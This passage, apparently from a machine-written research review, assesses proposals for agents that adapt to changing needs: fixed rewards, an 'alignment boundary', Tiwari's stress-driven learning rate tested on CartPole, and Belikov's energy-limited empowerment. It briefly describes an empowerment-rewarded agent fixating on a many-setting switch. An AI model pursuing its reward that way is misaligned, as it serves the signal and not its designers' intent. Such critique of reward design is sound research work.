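Keeping the agent's needs fixed prevents this kind of drift but also preserves the designer's mistakes. All 80 coin-test populations with fixed rewards died out. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* acknowledges that the safety of its approach depends critically on choosing directives that match human values.

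*Artificial Id* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a persistent drive, connected to a general-purpose reasoner, adapts to the consequences of its actions within a lasting "alignment boundary". Its experiment supports only the idea that such a drive can develop separately from the reasoner without a task-specific objective. The experiment did not test the combined system or the boundary, so there is no evidence yet that the boundary would prevent drift.

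### Two recent proposals

An agent may also be able to adapt while its reward stays the same. Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, proposes changing how the agent learns. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes putting agents with general-purpose rewards into bodies that run out of energy. Only some of their claims about non-stationary environments rest on experiments:

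| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Tiwari: a learning rate that rises after failures speeds recovery from a change in physics | Experiment with five random seeds |
| Tiwari: curiosity alone is not enough for this recovery | Experiment without the learning-rate signal, reported without a score |
| Tiwari: the signals help when rewards reverse | Test described, but no result |
| Tiwari: the same principles would help large language models | Conjecture |
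| Belikov: limited energy keeps agents from repeating one rewarding activity forever | Argument and proposed experiment |
| Belikov: other agents or a changing world can interrupt such behaviour | Conjecture |
| Belikov: agents with fixed intrinsic objectives can run out of new behaviour | Argument without an experiment |

Tiwari's agent trains with PPO and has three internal signals. "Stress" is a running average of its negative prediction errors, and it sets the learning rate:

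α = 0.0003 × (1 + 5 tanh σ)

Here σ is stress, and tanh keeps the rate below six times its base value. "Curiosity" adjusts how randomly the agent acts, and "confidence" limits how much the agent's policy can change in one update. None of the signals changes the reward.

The experiment uses CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. After 500 episodes, gravity triples and the pole's mass doubles. The agent with all three signals recovered in 45 episodes and had a success rate of 76.5%, compared with 18.6% for ordinary PPO, which never recovered.

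That baseline could barely learn by the time gravity changed, because its learning rate had decayed to 0.00001. The new agent's rate rose to about 0.0018, 180 times as high. An agent without the stress adjustment also failed, which suggests that stress mattered, but Tiwari did not test an agent with a constant rate of 0.0018. Such an agent might do just as well, because the new agent's rate stayed near its maximum. Its stress reached 3.5 after the change and settled at about 4 even after performance recovered. The digit-classifying network's learning rate similarly stayed high in calm seasons. A third agent, with a standard curiosity reward, supposedly took more than 800 episodes to recover, but only 500 remained after the change.

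Balancing the pole was still the right goal under the new physics, so the old reward wasn't misleading. The planned reversal test would be more relevant to changing needs. In that test, a red key earns 10 points and a blue key loses 1, and then the two keys swap values.

Belikov focuses on intrinsic rewards, which an agent computes from its own experience. One is empowerment, which measures how much control the agent's actions give it over what happens next. An agent that can reliably move in any of four directions has 2 bits of empowerment. An agent rewarded for empowerment may play forever with a switch that has many settings, because the switch gives it so much control. Belikov thinks that changing the agent probably can't solve this problem, but that a limited energy supply might.

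In the proposed predator-prey world, low energy makes movements weaker and less predictable. If a tired agent moves in its chosen direction 70% of the time and in each of the other three 10% of the time, its empowerment drops from 2 bits to 0.64. It therefore has a reason to look for food, although eating earns no direct reward. The need for food would come from how the body works, without a designer adding it to the reward or the agent rewriting its goals.

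Belikov plans to compare this agent with one whose movements don't depend on energy, and to measure how quickly agents recover after running low. The world may also contain prey that try to escape, but its rules stay constant. A test of adaptation would change what counts as food halfway through the agent's life.
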